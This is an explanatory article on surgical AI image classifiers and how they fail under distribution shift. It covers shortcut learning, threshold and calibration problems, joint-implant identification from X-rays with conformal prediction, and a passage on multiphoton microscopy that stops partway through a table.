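# AI image classification in surgery, and how it fails when live images differ from its training images

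## How surgical image classifiers use stored images

A surgical image classifier is software that assigns an image from an operation, or part of one, to one of a fixed set of categories. The categories might be benign and malignant, the names of organs and instruments, or the models of artificial joint that a surgeon may find in a patient who needs a repair. Surgeons make the same judgments by eye and are sometimes wrong. *The Role of Staging Laparoscopy for Gastric Cancer Patients*, a review, describes a survey in which ten surgeons looked at images of growths on the lining of the abdomen and misidentified 36% of the metastases (deposits of cancer that has spread from elsewhere). An early neural network tested on the same growths did no better than chance.

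Newer systems can label anatomy on live video during surgery. In August 2026, newspapers reported an operation in London in which software marked structures such as blood vessels and nerves while surgeons removed a tumour from the pituitary, a gland at the base of the brain. ETV Bharat's *AI Has Entered The Operating Room* (2026) repeated the claim that this was a world first, which may be true of pituitary surgery but not of surgery in general. *Artificial Intelligence for Automated Recognition of Hepatocystic Anatomy During Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* (Cosma, Molnar and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 39 reports on software for gallbladder removal, six of which already described feasibility trials in the operating room. Another 24 described only offline trials or tests on the developers' own data. No study in the review showed that the software reduced harm to patients.

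### From camera to answer

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Real-time multicenter semantic segmentation for laparoscopic gastrectomy*, built a system that outlines instruments and organs in video of keyhole stomach removal. A laparoscope, the rod-shaped camera used in keyhole surgery, sends video to a recording unit, which feeds it to a laptop. The laptop searches each frame for 11 categories of instrument and 7 categories of organ. A separate monitor shows the video with a coloured outline around each thing found, and the surgical team can switch categories off when the picture gets crowded. The system produces these outlines by segmentation, which means classifying every pixel instead of the image as a whole.

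The laptop receives each frame as a grid of numbers, about 6.2 million of them for a 1920 by 1080 pixel image with one value each for red, green and blue. Preprocessing reduces these to a standard form. *Noise Injection* (Mai and Hall, 2025) describes a typical method for chest X-rays, which crops the image to the lungs, rescales the brightness to 256 levels, and shrinks the result to 224 by 224 pixels. Shrinking removes detail. If a developer shrank a whole surgical frame to that width, a growth 40 pixels across on the monitor would be about 5 pixels across when the classifier processed it.

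A neural network then turns the pixels into features, a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers that summarise the image. It computes them through a long chain of multiplications and additions, using multipliers, called weights, that were set during training. A feature need not correspond to anything a surgeon could name. A smaller final stage, the classification head, combines the features into one score for each category. Mai and Hall took a network that other developers had trained on everyday photographs, kept the weights that produce the features unchanged, and trained only the head, on 509 X-rays.

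To turn a score into an answer, someone has to choose a decision threshold, the score above which the software reports "malignant". The choice depends on what the software is for. Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*, point out that software for sorting urgent cases must miss almost nothing, even if that means false alarms, whereas software that acts as a second reader of breast scans should err about as often as a human reader does. Developers usually fix the threshold before the system reaches a hospital, and it then stays the same whatever camera the hospital uses.

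All this has to happen quickly, because an outline that trails the tissue by a quarter of a second marks the wrong place whenever the camera moves. *Artificial Intelligence in Esophagectomy*, a review, reports that papers on surgical video generally use "real time" to mean 25 to 40 frames a second, or less than 50 milliseconds a frame, and warns that most of the models reached such speeds on recorded video. *Artificial intelligence for perioperative precision in surgical oncology* adds that the delay that matters is the total from camera to display, which includes more than the network's computing time.

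### Three uses of stored images

Some systems search a library of stored images when they classify a new one, but most surgical image classifiers do not. This surprises people because popular accounts tend to describe the computer as comparing the patient with thousands of earlier cases.

A network uses its stored images during training, months before it classifies anything in the operating room. The training software runs a labelled image through the network, measures how far the scores are from the label, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this many times over the whole training database. *Prvič v zgodovini*, in Slovenske novice, reported that the London system was trained on hundreds of videos of pituitary operations on which researchers had marked the anatomy. After training, the network keeps only the weights, so the developers could delete every video without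 changing its answers. For the same reason, correcting a wrong label in the database has no effect in the operating room until someone retrains the network, and the software has no earlier case to show a surgeon who asks why it called a lesion malignant.

A retrieval system converts the new image and each image in a reference library into features, then returns the stored images whose features are closest to the new image's. Closeness is often measured by cosine similarity, which treats two feature lists as arrows and takes the cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. *Accurate and Scalable Multimodal Pathology Retrieval via Attentive Vision-Language Alignment* (2025) describes a retrieval system for pathology slides, which are thin, stained slices of tissue that pathologists read under a microscope. The system returns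 past cases together with their reports. In *Pathology foundation models for training-free case retrieval in salivary gland tumors* (2026), the correct diagnosis was among the five closest candidates in up to 81.3% of cases, with no training for the task. This is a lenient test, since four of the five diagnoses can be wrong, but the pathologist can look at all five.

A library of stored images is easier to correct than a network because a new entry takes effect at the next search. However, the search always returns the nearest stored image, even when it is a poor match, so a search for an implant missing from the library will still return another implant. Retrieval also depends on training, because the features it compares come from a trained network. If that network responds strongly to something irrelevant, the search will too.

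Registration finds where something is in the live image by aligning that image with a stored scan or three-dimensional model of the same patient. The system finds landmarks or surfaces that appear in both, computes the shift and rotation that align them, and draws the hidden tumour or vessel at the corresponding spot. If tissue bends, the system must also estimate the bending. Zhang and colleagues give this as the reason for recognising structures afresh in each live image. Models from a preoperative scan suit solid organs, they write, but the stomach changes shape as surgeons pull on it and inflate the abdomen with gas.

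Clinical evidence for registration is limited, even in the liver. *Artificial intelligence for perioperative precision in surgical oncology* cites a comparison of 33 operations that used such overlays with 212 that did not. In six of the 212 and none of the 33, surgeons had to abandon the keyhole approach because they could not find the tumour. At the larger group's rate, 33 operations would produce about one such case, so the absence of any is weak evidence that the overlays helped. The operations with overlays also took about 10% longer.

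### How live images come to differ from the stored ones

All three uses depend on some resemblance between the live image and the stored ones. Distribution shift is a systematic difference between the images a system was trained on and those it classifies in use. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019) sorts these shifts by cause, and most of the kinds below follow its scheme. It also states that there is no guarantee of how a model will perform on variation that its training data lacked, a limit that applies to every kind.

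Image acquisition is the most familiar cause. The camera, light, smoke or blur changes the picture while the tissue stays the same. The effect is hard to measure in real operations because smoke appears when a hot instrument touches tissue, so it coincides with particular instrument positions. In *SegSTRONG-C*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by using a surgical robot. They recorded its movements over animal tissue and replayed them exactly, adding fog from a machine, then fake blood, then dimmed light. Networks trained only on clean frames became markedly worse at outlining the instruments, partly because the altered frames differed from their training images and partly because less was visible.

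Developers can create this shift unintentionally. Zhang and colleagues removed blurry frames before training, which is a common and understandable step. According to *Artificial intelligence-assisted endoscopic diagnosis of esophageal squamous cell carcinoma*, collections of still images often leave out motion blur, bubbles, mucus, bleeding, bad exposure and half-visible lesions. A live camera captures all of these. Castro and colleagues count such quality filtering as a separate source of acquisition shift.

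Live images can differ from training images because the patients differ, even when the camera is the same. In gallbladder surgery, the usual example is a badly inflamed or shrunken gallbladder, where scarring hides the ducts. Cosma and colleagues found that such difficult cases were under-represented in the research. *The silent trial* describes a model for detecting obstructed kidneys that lost much of its accuracy when its developers ran it on new patients. These patients were younger than the training patients (35 weeks old on average, compared with 61) and had more obstructions on the right side. The developers suspected that age and side explained the drop, but giving the model both improved it only slightly. The new images also looked different after identical preprocessing, so differences between the patients were probably not the only cause.

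Disease frequency can differ between training and live images even when each disease looks the same in both. A developer may train a network on equal numbers of benign and malignant growths, because that makes training easier, and then sell it to a hospital where one growth in ten is malignant. What the network learned about the appearance of cancer is still correct, but every probability it reports also depends on the cancer rate in its training set, which is five times the hospital's.

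Unseen categories are a different problem, because the software has no correct label to choose. The 18 categories of Zhang and colleagues include the stomach, liver and pancreas but not the spleen, which lies against the stomach. Their software can leave a region without an outline, but a classifier that must choose between "benign" and "malignant" will give one of those labels even to a tumour type absent from training or a smear on the lens.

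Hospitals can also label the same images differently. Before cutting anything in a gallbladder operation, surgeons try to reach the "critical view of safety", in which they have cleared the surrounding tissue and can see exactly two structures entering the gallbladder. Cosma and colleagues report that reviewers of surgical video disagree about whether a given operation reached this view, particularly about whether the clearing was complete. A network trained on a strict hospital's labels will therefore appear to make errors when tested against a lenient hospital's labels, even on identical images. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) ranks a change in the meaning of the labels as the most severe form of shift, and Castro and colleagues see no clear remedy other than aligning the labels or relabelling the images.

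### Why a network may learn the hospital

Suppose a cancer centre supplies most of the malignant images in a training database, a general hospital supplies most of the benign ones, and the cancer centre's camera produces slightly warmer colours. Colour then separates the two categories almost as well as the tumour's appearance does, and it is much simpler to compute. Because training rewards only correct answers, the classifier comes to rely on colour, which is known as shortcut learning. It still does well on test images from the same two hospitals because they have the same colour difference. At a third hospital, where the camera also produces warm colours but most tumours are benign, the classifier labels many benign tumours as malignant.

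Pathology images differ strongly between hospitals, partly because their colour depends on each laboratory's staining as well as on the scanner. In *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025) examined the features that ten large networks trained on tissue slides produced for 2,000 image patches from five cancer types and five centres. For each patch, they found the 50 nearest others by cosine distance and divided the number with the same cancer type by the number from the same centre. A ratio above 1 means that disease shapes the features more than the hospital does. One network reached 1.2, and the other nine fell below 1. A simple classifier using the features of a network called Phikon-v2 could identify the centre 99% of the time and the cancer type 83% of the time.

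A network can encode which hospital an image came from without misclassifying it, so de Jong and colleagues examined the mistakes. They classified each patch by its nearest neighbours, the simplest form of retrieval, and checked which centre the misleading neighbours came from. By chance, 20% would come from the patch's own centre. For Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest ones did, so the search was matching patches by hospital. Correcting the colours reduces the problem but does not remove it. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) cites a later evaluation of 20 such networks in which performance still dropped between centres after the stain was standardised and the features were statistically adjusted.

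The networks in *Synthetic and Real Inputs for Tool Segmentation in Robotic Surgery* (2020), which identify instruments in surgical video, were trained without any images of blood on an instrument. They learned to treat red pixels as background, so they labelled the bloodied parts of the instruments as background too.

### Measuring performance

Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that a system classifies as diseased, and specificity is the share of healthy cases that it classifies as healthy. Both depend on the threshold. Lowering it makes the system catch more cancers but also raise more false alarms.

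The area under the curve (AUC) measures how well a classifier ranks cases without depending on a single threshold. The curve plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate at every possible threshold, and the area under it equals the probability that a random diseased case scores higher than a random healthy one. An AUC of 50% is no better than chance, and 100% is a perfect ranking. The neural network that failed on abdominal growths had an AUC of 47%.

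To judge how likely the software's answer is to be right, a surgeon needs its predictive values, not just its sensitivity and specificity. The positive predictive value is the share of "malignant" answers that are right, and the negative predictive value is the same share for "benign" answers. Both change with how common the disease is, even when sensitivity and specificity stay the same. *Noninvasive Prediction of Occult Peritoneal Metastasis in Gastric Cancer Using Deep Learning* describes a model that uses CT scans taken before surgery to predict hidden cancer deposits in the abdomen. Its negative predictive value was 97.9% in the training patients and 90.9% in one outside group. The published sensitivities and specificities imply that about 11% of the training patients had such deposits, compared with 27% of the outside group. If sensitivity and specificity had stayed at their training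 levels, the higher frequency alone would have lowered the negative predictive value to about 94%. The rest of the fall came mainly from lower sensitivity.

Calibration is how closely a system's predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. If a well-calibrated system gives each growth in a large group a 70% chance of malignancy, about 70% of them turn out malignant. A system can rank cases perfectly and still be badly calibrated, for instance by assigning a 99% chance where 70% would be accurate.

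External validation means testing the finished system on patients from a hospital that supplied no training images. It is the main defence against shortcuts, since a new hospital's images have their own tint. In Mai and Hall's experiment, the AUC was 88.6% on X-rays from the collections used in training and 82.7% on X-rays from elsewhere. But a new hospital may use the same camera system. Zhang and colleagues' system found 75% of the labelled objects in five further videos from the home hospital and 77% in three videos from three other hospitals, but all three hospitals used a camera system that the home hospital also owned, and each contributed only one operation.

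### A shifted threshold

An example with invented numbers shows how a system can keep its AUC and lose its usefulness. The scores of benign growths follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and those of malignant growths follow the same distribution shifted to mean 2. The developer sets the threshold at 1, halfway between the means. This is one standard deviation above the benign mean, so 84% of benign growths score below it, which is the specificity. By symmetry, sensitivity is also 84%. The difference between a random malignant score and a random benign score has mean 2 and standard deviation √2, so it is positive 92% of the time, which makes the AUC 0.92.

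Now the hospital buys a camera with a brighter light, which raises every score by 1. Benign growths now average 1, which is the threshold, so half of them score above it. Malignant growths average 3, two standard deviations above the threshold. The AUC does not change, because the difference between any two scores stays the same. The table covers 1,000 patients with one growth each, 100 of them malignant.

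| | Old camera, threshold 1 | New camera, threshold 1 | New camera, threshold 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 92% | 92% | 92% |
| Sensitivity | 84% | 98% | 84% |
| Specificity | 84% | 50% | 84% |
| Cancers missed | 16 | 2 | 16 |
| False alarms | 143 | 450 | 143 |
| Positive predictive value | 37% | 18% | 37% |
| Negative predictive value | 98% | 99.5% | 98% |

With the new camera and the old threshold, more than four in five "malignant" answers are wrong. A dimmer camera that lowered every score by 1 would instead make the software miss half the cancers, and the AUC would still be 92%. Calibration also fails. Among these patients, a growth that scored 2 on the old camera had a 45% chance of being malignant. The same growth scores 3 on the new camera, and the software reports an 86% chance because it still uses the old relation between score and risk.

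Roschewitz and colleagues tested a breast-screening network on scanners from manufacturers it had never encountered. It still ranked cases well, but the balance of sensitivity and specificity at the fixed threshold shifted considerably. On one scanner, Youden's index (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect) was only 0.295. The researchers then stretched and shifted the new scores until their distribution matched that of the old scanner's scores, which required no diagnoses, and the index rose to 0.651. Images from about 250 patients were enough for this correction. On two other scanners, the correction restored the balance but barely changed the index.

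Matching the score distributions assumes that the patients have not changed. If a hospital has more high scores because it treats more cancer, matching lowers those scores and causes the classifier to miss cancers. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) notes that corrections for a change of scanner fail when disease frequency has changed, and that corrections for disease frequency assume nothing else has changed. A hospital therefore has to know which shift has occurred before it changes the threshold. The invented camera was also an easy case because it moved every score by the same amount. Smoke in front of a tumour removes the information that separated the scores, and changing the threshold cannot restore it.

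## Identifying joint implants from X-rays

A hip or knee replacement can loosen, wear out or become infected, and the patient may then need a second operation, known as a revision. To plan it, the surgeon has to know which implant the patient has, because one maker's parts often do not fit another's. A hip replacement consists of a metal stem in the thigh bone with a ball on top, and a cup in the pelvis with a liner in which the ball turns. If only the liner has worn out, the surgeon can replace it and leave the cup in place, but the new liner has to lock into that cup. A surgeon who brings the wrong liner may have to remove a firmly fixed cup, and some of the patient's bone can come out with it. Some stems also need an extraction tool made for that design, so the hospital has to know the design to order the tool.

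In a 2012 survey, American hip and knee surgeons estimated that they could not identify the implant before surgery in about 10% of cases, and that in about 2% they failed to identify it even during the operation. *Detecting total hip replacement prosthesis design on preoperative radiographs* (Borjali, Chen and colleagues, 2019) reports that the surgeons linked failure to identify the implant before surgery to longer operations, more blood and bone loss, and the need to bring two or more implants. Identification took a median of 20 minutes of the surgeon's time and 30 minutes of the staff's per case. Incomplete records are a large part of the problem, and by three years after the first operation more than 40% of revision patients go to a different hospital for the revision. Nearly all revision patients have an X-ray, so developers have trained classifiers to identify the implant from it.

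### Training on known implants

Borjali and colleagues trained a network to name the stem of a hip implant from a front-view X-ray. They collected X-rays of 252 patients who had one of three stems (130 Accolade II, 93 Corail and 29 S-ROM) and took the correct name from each patient's operation note. They used 80% of the X-rays for training, 10% for validation (choosing settings such as the learning rate) and 10% for the final test. During training, the software slightly varied the position and magnification of the X-rays so that the network would tolerate such differences later. When a surgeon gives the finished network a new X-ray, it returns one of the three names in about five seconds.

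The network correctly identified the implant in all 25 test X-rays, but the test was small. A network that misidentified one implant in ten would still get all 25 right about 7% of the time, and only about three of the X-rays could have shown an S-ROM.

The researchers also mapped which pixels most influenced the network's answers. The tip of the stem mattered for all three designs. This surprised the researchers, but when they looked again, they could also tell the stems apart by the tip. For Accolade II and S-ROM stems, the network also relied on the cup. The cup is a separate part, so the network may have learned which cups this hospital's surgeons preferred to use with each stem. If so, the cup would be a less reliable clue at a hospital with different preferences. For the Corail, the network relied partly on a collar near the top of the stem. Every Corail in the study had a collar, but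 the maker also sells a version without one.

The implants also differ in age. These patients had recently received their first hip replacement, whereas a revision patient's implant may have sunk, tilted or broken since the original surgery.

Gong, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Automated identification of hip arthroplasty implants using artificial intelligence*, trained separate networks on stems and cups of four designs. They divided the data by patient so that X-rays of the same hip could not appear in both the training and test data. They report an accuracy of 91.5% for stems, but that figure is the average of the four designs' precision (positive predictive value). Their results table shows that the networks correctly identified 62 of 71 stems (87%) and 55 of 71 cups (77%).

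*Understanding the use of artificial intelligence for implant analysis* (Shah, Lavu and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 16 studies of implant identification. The table below describes eight of them, including those led by Yi, Tiwari, Karnuta, Patel and Klemt. The split column gives the percentages of the data used for training, validation and testing.

| Study | Joint | X-rays | Designs | Split | Accuracy |
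|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borjali and colleagues | Hip | 252 | 3 | 80:10:10 | 100% |
| Borjali's later study | Hip | 402 | 9 | 80:10:10 | 78% |
| Gong and colleagues | Hip | 357 | 4 | 60:30:10 | 87% (stems) |
| Yi | Knee | 274 | 2 | 70:10:20 | 100% |
| Tiwari | Knee | 521 | 6 | 70:20:10 | 22.2% to 99.6% |
| Karnuta | Knee | 682 | 9 | 80:10:10 | 98.9% |
| Patel | Hip and knee | 1,349 | 12 | 70:20:10 | 98.9% |
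| Klemt | Hip and knee | 11,204 | 38 | 80:20, no third set | 96.3% to 98.2% |

When Borjali's team increased the number of implant designs from three to nine, accuracy fell from 100% to 78%, below the 85% that human experts achieved. Patel's network beat all five specialists who took the same test, the best of whom scored 85.6%. Klemt's study was by far the largest, but its score comes from the 2,241 X-rays that Mass General's *AI Accurately Identifies Both Primary and Revision Arthroplasty Implants From Plain Radiographs* describes as the validation set. If the team also used those images to choose its settings, the score is somewhat inflated.

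### Reading the accuracy figures

For knee implants, Shah and colleagues report accuracies from 22.2% to 100%, with a median of 98.9%. The lowest figure comes from Tiwari's study, which tested seven networks on the same task. MobileNet scored 99.6%, ResNet-50 scored 51.4%, and EfficientNet B7 scored 22.2%, little better than the 17% expected from random guessing among six designs. The median uses only the best network from each knee study, all of which scored at least 96%. A hospital would not install the 22.2% network, but it also cannot assume that the best of the seven will stay the best on new X-rays, because some of its lead may be due to chance. It is also uncertain which network did best, since Zhang, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *Application of artificial intelligence in X-ray imaging analysis for knee arthroplasty*, give the best score in Tiwari's study as 95.5%, from a different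 network.

"Accuracy" does not always mean the share of implants named correctly. Karnuta's knee system had nine designs, a sensitivity of 94.6%, a specificity of 99.4% and an accuracy of 98.9%. These numbers fit together if the researchers treated each X-ray as nine yes-or-no questions, one per design, and counted the right answers:

(94.6% + 8 × 99.4%) / 9 = 98.9%

When accuracy is counted this way, a system that mistakes design A for design B still scores 78% for that implant, because it answers seven of the nine questions correctly. The share of implants named correctly is closer to the sensitivity.

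The gap between accuracy and sensitivity grows when the system is tested on X-rays from elsewhere. Karnuta, Shaikh and colleagues externally validated the system across several centres in *Artificial Intelligence for Automated Implant Identification in Knee Arthroplasty*. Zhang, Hui and colleagues list its accuracy as 97.4% and its sensitivity as 89.2%. A surgeon who read only the accuracy would expect one in 38 implants to be misidentified, but the sensitivity suggests about one in nine.

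Most systems have not had even this test. Yapıcı (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Arthroplasty*, examined 150 publications on AI for joint replacement, covering many tasks besides identification. Of these, 27 reported external validation of an unchanged model, and 12 of the 27 concerned one commercial planning program. Yapıcı does not count a random split of X-rays pooled from several hospitals as external validation, because each hospital's images can end up in both the training and test sets.

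### An implant missing from the list

Every classifier in the table chooses from a fixed list of designs. A formula called softmax turns the network's raw scores, which can be any numbers, into probabilities. For three designs A, B and C with raw scores a, b and c, the probability of design A is:

P(A) = e^a / (e^a + e^b + e^c)

Here e is the constant, about 2.718. The other two probabilities have the same denominator, so the three always add up to 1. The denominator has no term for "none of these", so if the patient has a fourth design, the formula still divides the full 100% among A, B and C.

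In the invented example below, the first X-ray shows design A and the second shows a stem that was absent from training.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design A: raw scores | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| Design A: e to the power of the score | 2,981 | 148 | 55 |
| Design A: probabilities | 93.6% | 4.7% | 1.7% |
| Absent design: raw scores | 3 | 0 | −1 |
| Absent design: e to the power of the score | 20.1 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
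| Absent design: probabilities | 93.6% | 4.7% | 1.7% |

The second stem matches every known design much less well, so all its raw scores are 5 points lower. But lowering every score by 5 divides the top and bottom of the formula by the same number, so the probabilities do not change. The surgeon sees "design A, 93.6%" both times, and a rule that accepts only answers above 90% would accept both.

If the software is shown an implant design that was not in its training images, and that design resembles two known designs equally, it may report about 50% for each, and the surgeon will know to be careful. If the new design resembles one known design more than the others, the software may confidently give the wrong answer.

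This failure could be common. The three stems in Borjali and colleagues' study made up only 53% of those in use at their hospital during the study period. Even if the network never confused the three with one another, it would misname the other 47%. Gong and colleagues left out every design with 30 or fewer X-rays, and they warn against using their network on other models. That is sensible, but surgeons are least likely to recognise old and rare implants unaided. A lower minimum would include more designs, but some would have very few X-rays for training. According to Gong and colleagues, an earlier study by Kang covered 29 hip implants with 170 X-rays, and 24 of the implants had fewer than ten each.

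### THA-AID

In *THA-AID*, Rouzrokh, Mickley and colleagues (2024) built a hip implant classifier that can report uncertainty. They trained it on 241,419 X-rays to recognise 20 stems and 8 cups from the front, the side or an oblique angle. It correctly identified 98.9% of both stems and cups on test X-rays held back from the same source, and 97.0% of stems on X-rays from another centre. The external figure does not cover cups. Carey's report on the team's conference talk, *Seeking trustworthy automated detection for hip implant*, describes a comparison on 200 images in which the software scored 97.5% and the better of two surgeons scored 87%.

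THA-AID expresses uncertainty through conformal prediction, which returns a list of possible designs instead of a single name. The list is longer when the X-ray is harder to classify. To set its length, developers set aside some X-rays with known answers and check the probability the network assigned to the correct design in each.

Suppose developers set aside 99 X-rays and will accept a list that omits the correct design 10% of the time. They find that the network gave the correct design a probability of at least 5% in 90 of the 99, so they program the software to list every design that gets at least 5%. For a new X-ray with probabilities of 70% for design A, 26% for B and 4% for C, it lists A and B. If new X-rays come from the same population as those set aside, the list will contain the correct design at least 90% of the time, even if the network is poor, though a poor network will give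 longer lists.

The team used a version called Mondrian cross-conformal prediction. "Mondrian" means each design gets its own cutoff, so good results on common stems cannot hide failures on rare ones. "Cross-conformal" means different parts of the data serve in turn as the set-aside X-rays.

A list is useful only if it is short. Wyles, Rouzrokh and colleagues (2024), in a conference abstract also titled *THA-AID*, report how often the list contained the right answer and how often it contained only one name.

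| Test X-rays | Tolerated error | List contains correct design | List has one name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stems, internal | 1% | 99.6% | 82.6% |
| Cups, internal | 2.5% | 98.4% | 40.7% |
| Implants from another centre | Not given | 98.2% | 90.6% |

So about six in ten cups did not get a list with a single design. Cups look much alike on X-rays, and Gong and colleagues' networks also did worse on them than on stems. At the other centre, lists with a single design were more common, but slightly fewer lists were correct. Conformal prediction's guarantee does not apply there, because the X-rays come from a different population.

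A list also doesn't solve the problem of an implant missing from the known designs, because every name on the list still comes from those designs. With the 5% cutoff, the list for the missing stem in the softmax example would contain only design A.

THA-AID therefore has a separate outlier detector, intended to catch images unlike those in training. Such detectors commonly measure how far an image's features lie from those of the training images and flag it beyond a set distance. The software can then abstain, giving no answer. Rouzrokh and colleagues report that their detector caught more than 99% of out-of-domain images and more than 89% of in-domain outliers, which resemble the training X-rays more closely. The out-of-domain images were partly an easy test. According to Carey, they included everyday photographs and X-rays of chests and knees, which surgeons would not submit to identify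 a hip implant. They also included hips with implants absent from training, which are the cases that matter in revision surgery, but the combined figure does not show how many of those the detector caught.

Carey reports that accuracy on the other centre's X-rays reached 100% once the team had removed the 39.7% that looked most unusual. If the software abstained on those X-rays, the surgeon would have to identify about two implants in five without help, although the software had identified most of them correctly.

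Yapıcı found that only 5 of 172 publications on AI for joint replacement included a way to decline or flag unfamiliar images. One knee system, TKA-AID, correctly identified 99.7% of implants in its internal test and flagged 93.0% of out-of-distribution images. It would still have classified the other 7%.

### Angles, partial views and live X-rays

Most of these systems read X-rays taken before surgery. All 20 studies in Shah and colleagues' wider review of implant software used stored X-rays from past patients.

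Surgeons can also take live X-rays during an operation, a technique called fluoroscopy. A C-shaped arm holds the X-ray source on one side of the patient and the detector on the other. The image often covers less of the body than a standard X-ray, so it may cut off the end of a long stem, and metal instruments may hide other parts of the implant. The angle depends on how the patient is lying and where the arm fits around the table. A network's high accuracy on standard X-rays is therefore weak evidence that it will be accurate on live ones, particularly if it relies on the tip of the stem.

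An implant's apparent shape depends on the viewing angle because an X-ray flattens a solid object. Stems differ partly in their offset, the sideways distance from the shaft to the centre of the ball. If the leg rotates, the apparent offset shrinks in proportion to the cosine of the angle. A 40 mm offset looks like 35 mm after a rotation of 30 degrees, which could make one design resemble another. *A Hybrid Automatic Model for Circle Detection in X-Ray Imagery* notes that pelvic orientation and beam geometry also affect established methods of measuring wear and movement in hip implants.

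Training on several views can help. Rouzrokh and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between THA-AID's front, side and oblique views, although the conference abstract reports a significant decrease in one sentence and equally good performance in another. These were planned views of the hip, and patients who cannot lie straight are harder to image. *UNSCT-HRNet* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes irregular postures and hidden landmarks as significant challenges for software that locates reference points on hip X-rays, and builds the uncertainty about those points into its network.

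### Choosing the size

Surgeons also need to choose the right implant size, in both first replacements and revisions. *AI-Guided Femoral Stem Sizing Improves Accuracy and Reduces Risk* (Murphy, Dunn and colleagues, 2026) lists sinking, loosening and fracture of the surrounding bone among the complications that accurate stem sizing helps to prevent. Surgeons traditionally plan the size by templating, or laying outlines of the implant over the X-ray.

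Magnification makes implants harder to identify from X-rays. X-rays spread out from a point, so the image is larger than the bone. The enlargement equals the distance from source to detector divided by the distance from source to bone. With the detector 100 cm from the source, a hip 10 cm in front of the detector appears 11% too large, and one 15 cm in front, as in a larger patient, appears 18% too large. A 50 mm socket would measure 55.6 mm in the first patient and 58.8 mm in the second. A surgeon who corrected both by 11% would estimate the second socket at 53 mm. Cups commonly come in 2 mm steps, so this estimate is more than a full size too large. Radiographers can show the scale by placing a metal ball of known size beside the joint, but the ball has to be the same distance from the detector as the bone.

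Yu, Cho and colleagues (2024) tried to predict knee implant sizes from X-rays without any such marker. They used 1,412 X-rays from 714 patients and held back 20% for testing. They treated the size the surgeon had chosen with trial implants during the operation as the correct one. The network predicted the exact size for 91% of thigh-bone parts and 87% of shin-bone parts, and came within one size for 99% and 98%. For comparison, they cite a study in which surgeons using templates got the exact size in 34% of cases and came within one size in 57.5%.

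The comparison is too favourable to the software. There were only four thigh-bone sizes, so a program that always chose the second would be within one size for three of them. The researchers chose the test set by image, so one view of a knee could be in the training set and another view of the same knee in the test set. They left out patients whose implant size the surgeon had to adjust because of rotation or the gap between the bones. One surgeon did all the operations, with implants from one maker. Yu and colleagues warn that the imaging device and method would affect the predictions, and that the network could fail on patients larger than the small-framed Asian patients it was trained on.

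In other studies, accuracy varies more for predicting the exact implant size than for predicting the nearest few sizes. Yapıcı reports that early models based on details such as age and height predicted the exact knee size about 40% of the time, compared with about 89% for recent models based on X-rays. For hips, a meta-analysis in the same review found that AI-assisted three-dimensional planning had 3.85 times the odds of predicting the exact cup size, compared with flat templates. If templates were right 40% of the time, AI-assisted planning would be right 72% of the time. Some of the gain may come from the three-dimensional image, which would also help a surgeon working without AI.

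The right size also depends partly on the surgeon. *Technologies for Preoperative Implant Size Estimation* (Hu and Domanski, 2023), a patent for the implant maker Smith & Nephew, compares a general model with models fitted to five individual surgeons. Average accuracy for the thigh-bone part rose from 94.5% with the general model to 96.0% with the fitted ones. The gain is small and the figures are the company's own, but it makes sense that surgeons who prefer a looser or tighter fit would label the same knee differently. The patent's software also adds up its confidence in the most likely sizes, and if the total is too low, it warns the surgeon and recommends templating.

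### Checking the answer

The best check on a classifier is usually the record of the first operation. Hospitals often keep the stickers from the implant packaging, which give the maker and catalogue number and are more reliable than a surgeon's dictated summary. In 2014 the US regulator began requiring makers to label devices with unique identifiers, but that does not help patients who received their implants earlier. Staff should also check the side and the date, because the patient may have two artificial hips or have had a revision since the record was made.

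If there is no record of the implant, a second X-ray view is an easy way to check the software's answer. If the software gives different names to the front and side views of one implant, at least one name is wrong. Matching names give some support, but both could be wrong if the implant's design was missing from the training images and resembles the same known design in both views. The surgeon can also compare the X-ray with reference images of the named implant, looking for details such as a collar or the shape of the tip.

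Many implants carry engraved markings that identify them, but the surgeon can read these only after exposing the part, when it is too late to order anything. On a stem, the markings may also lie under the ball or inside the bone. Before surgery, a list of two possible designs is therefore more useful than a single confident identification, because the hospital can have parts and tools for both in the operating room.

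Finally, surgeons try temporary parts before fixing the permanent ones. These trial parts are good for checking size but poor for identifying the manufacturer. The cone on which the ball sits can be nearly the same shape in two manufacturers' stems, so a ball that seems to fit may still be the wrong one.

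## A tissue microscope moved from the laboratory to the operating room

A classifier can fail on a familiar kind of tissue because the images come from a different instrument. *Real-time intraoperative diagnosis by deep neural network driven multiphoton virtual histology* (You, Sun and colleagues, 2019) reports such a failure for breast cancer. The researchers trained a network on images from a microscope in their laboratory at the University of Illinois, then ran it on images from a portable version in an operating room. The AUC was 95% on the laboratory images and 53%, close to chance, on the operating-room images.

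Surgeons want a fast way to examine tissue because they often cannot see where a tumour ends. A pathologist normally preserves, slices and stains the tissue, which takes days. Freezing it instead cuts the wait to tens of minutes but often gives poorer slices. The Illinois microscope images fresh, unstained tissue, and the researchers wanted the network to report a probability of cancer within minutes.

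### What the microscope measures

A multiphoton microscope fires very short pulses of near-infrared laser light at one point of the tissue at a time. At the focus, the light is so intense that two or three photons can act together like a single photon with two or three times the energy. The tissue then gives off light of a shorter wavelength than the laser's, and a detector records how much. This microscope records four signals, whereas the Raman microscope used on brain tumours detects molecular vibrations. *Intraoperative Label-Free Multimodal Nonlinear Optical Imaging for Point-of-Procedure Cancer Diagnostics* (Yang, Park and colleagues, 2021), a review from the same laboratory, describes the four signals as follows.

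| Signal | Photons acting together | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Second-harmonic generation | 2 | Collagen fibres |
| Third-harmonic generation | 3 | Boundaries, such as cell membranes and the edges of fat droplets |
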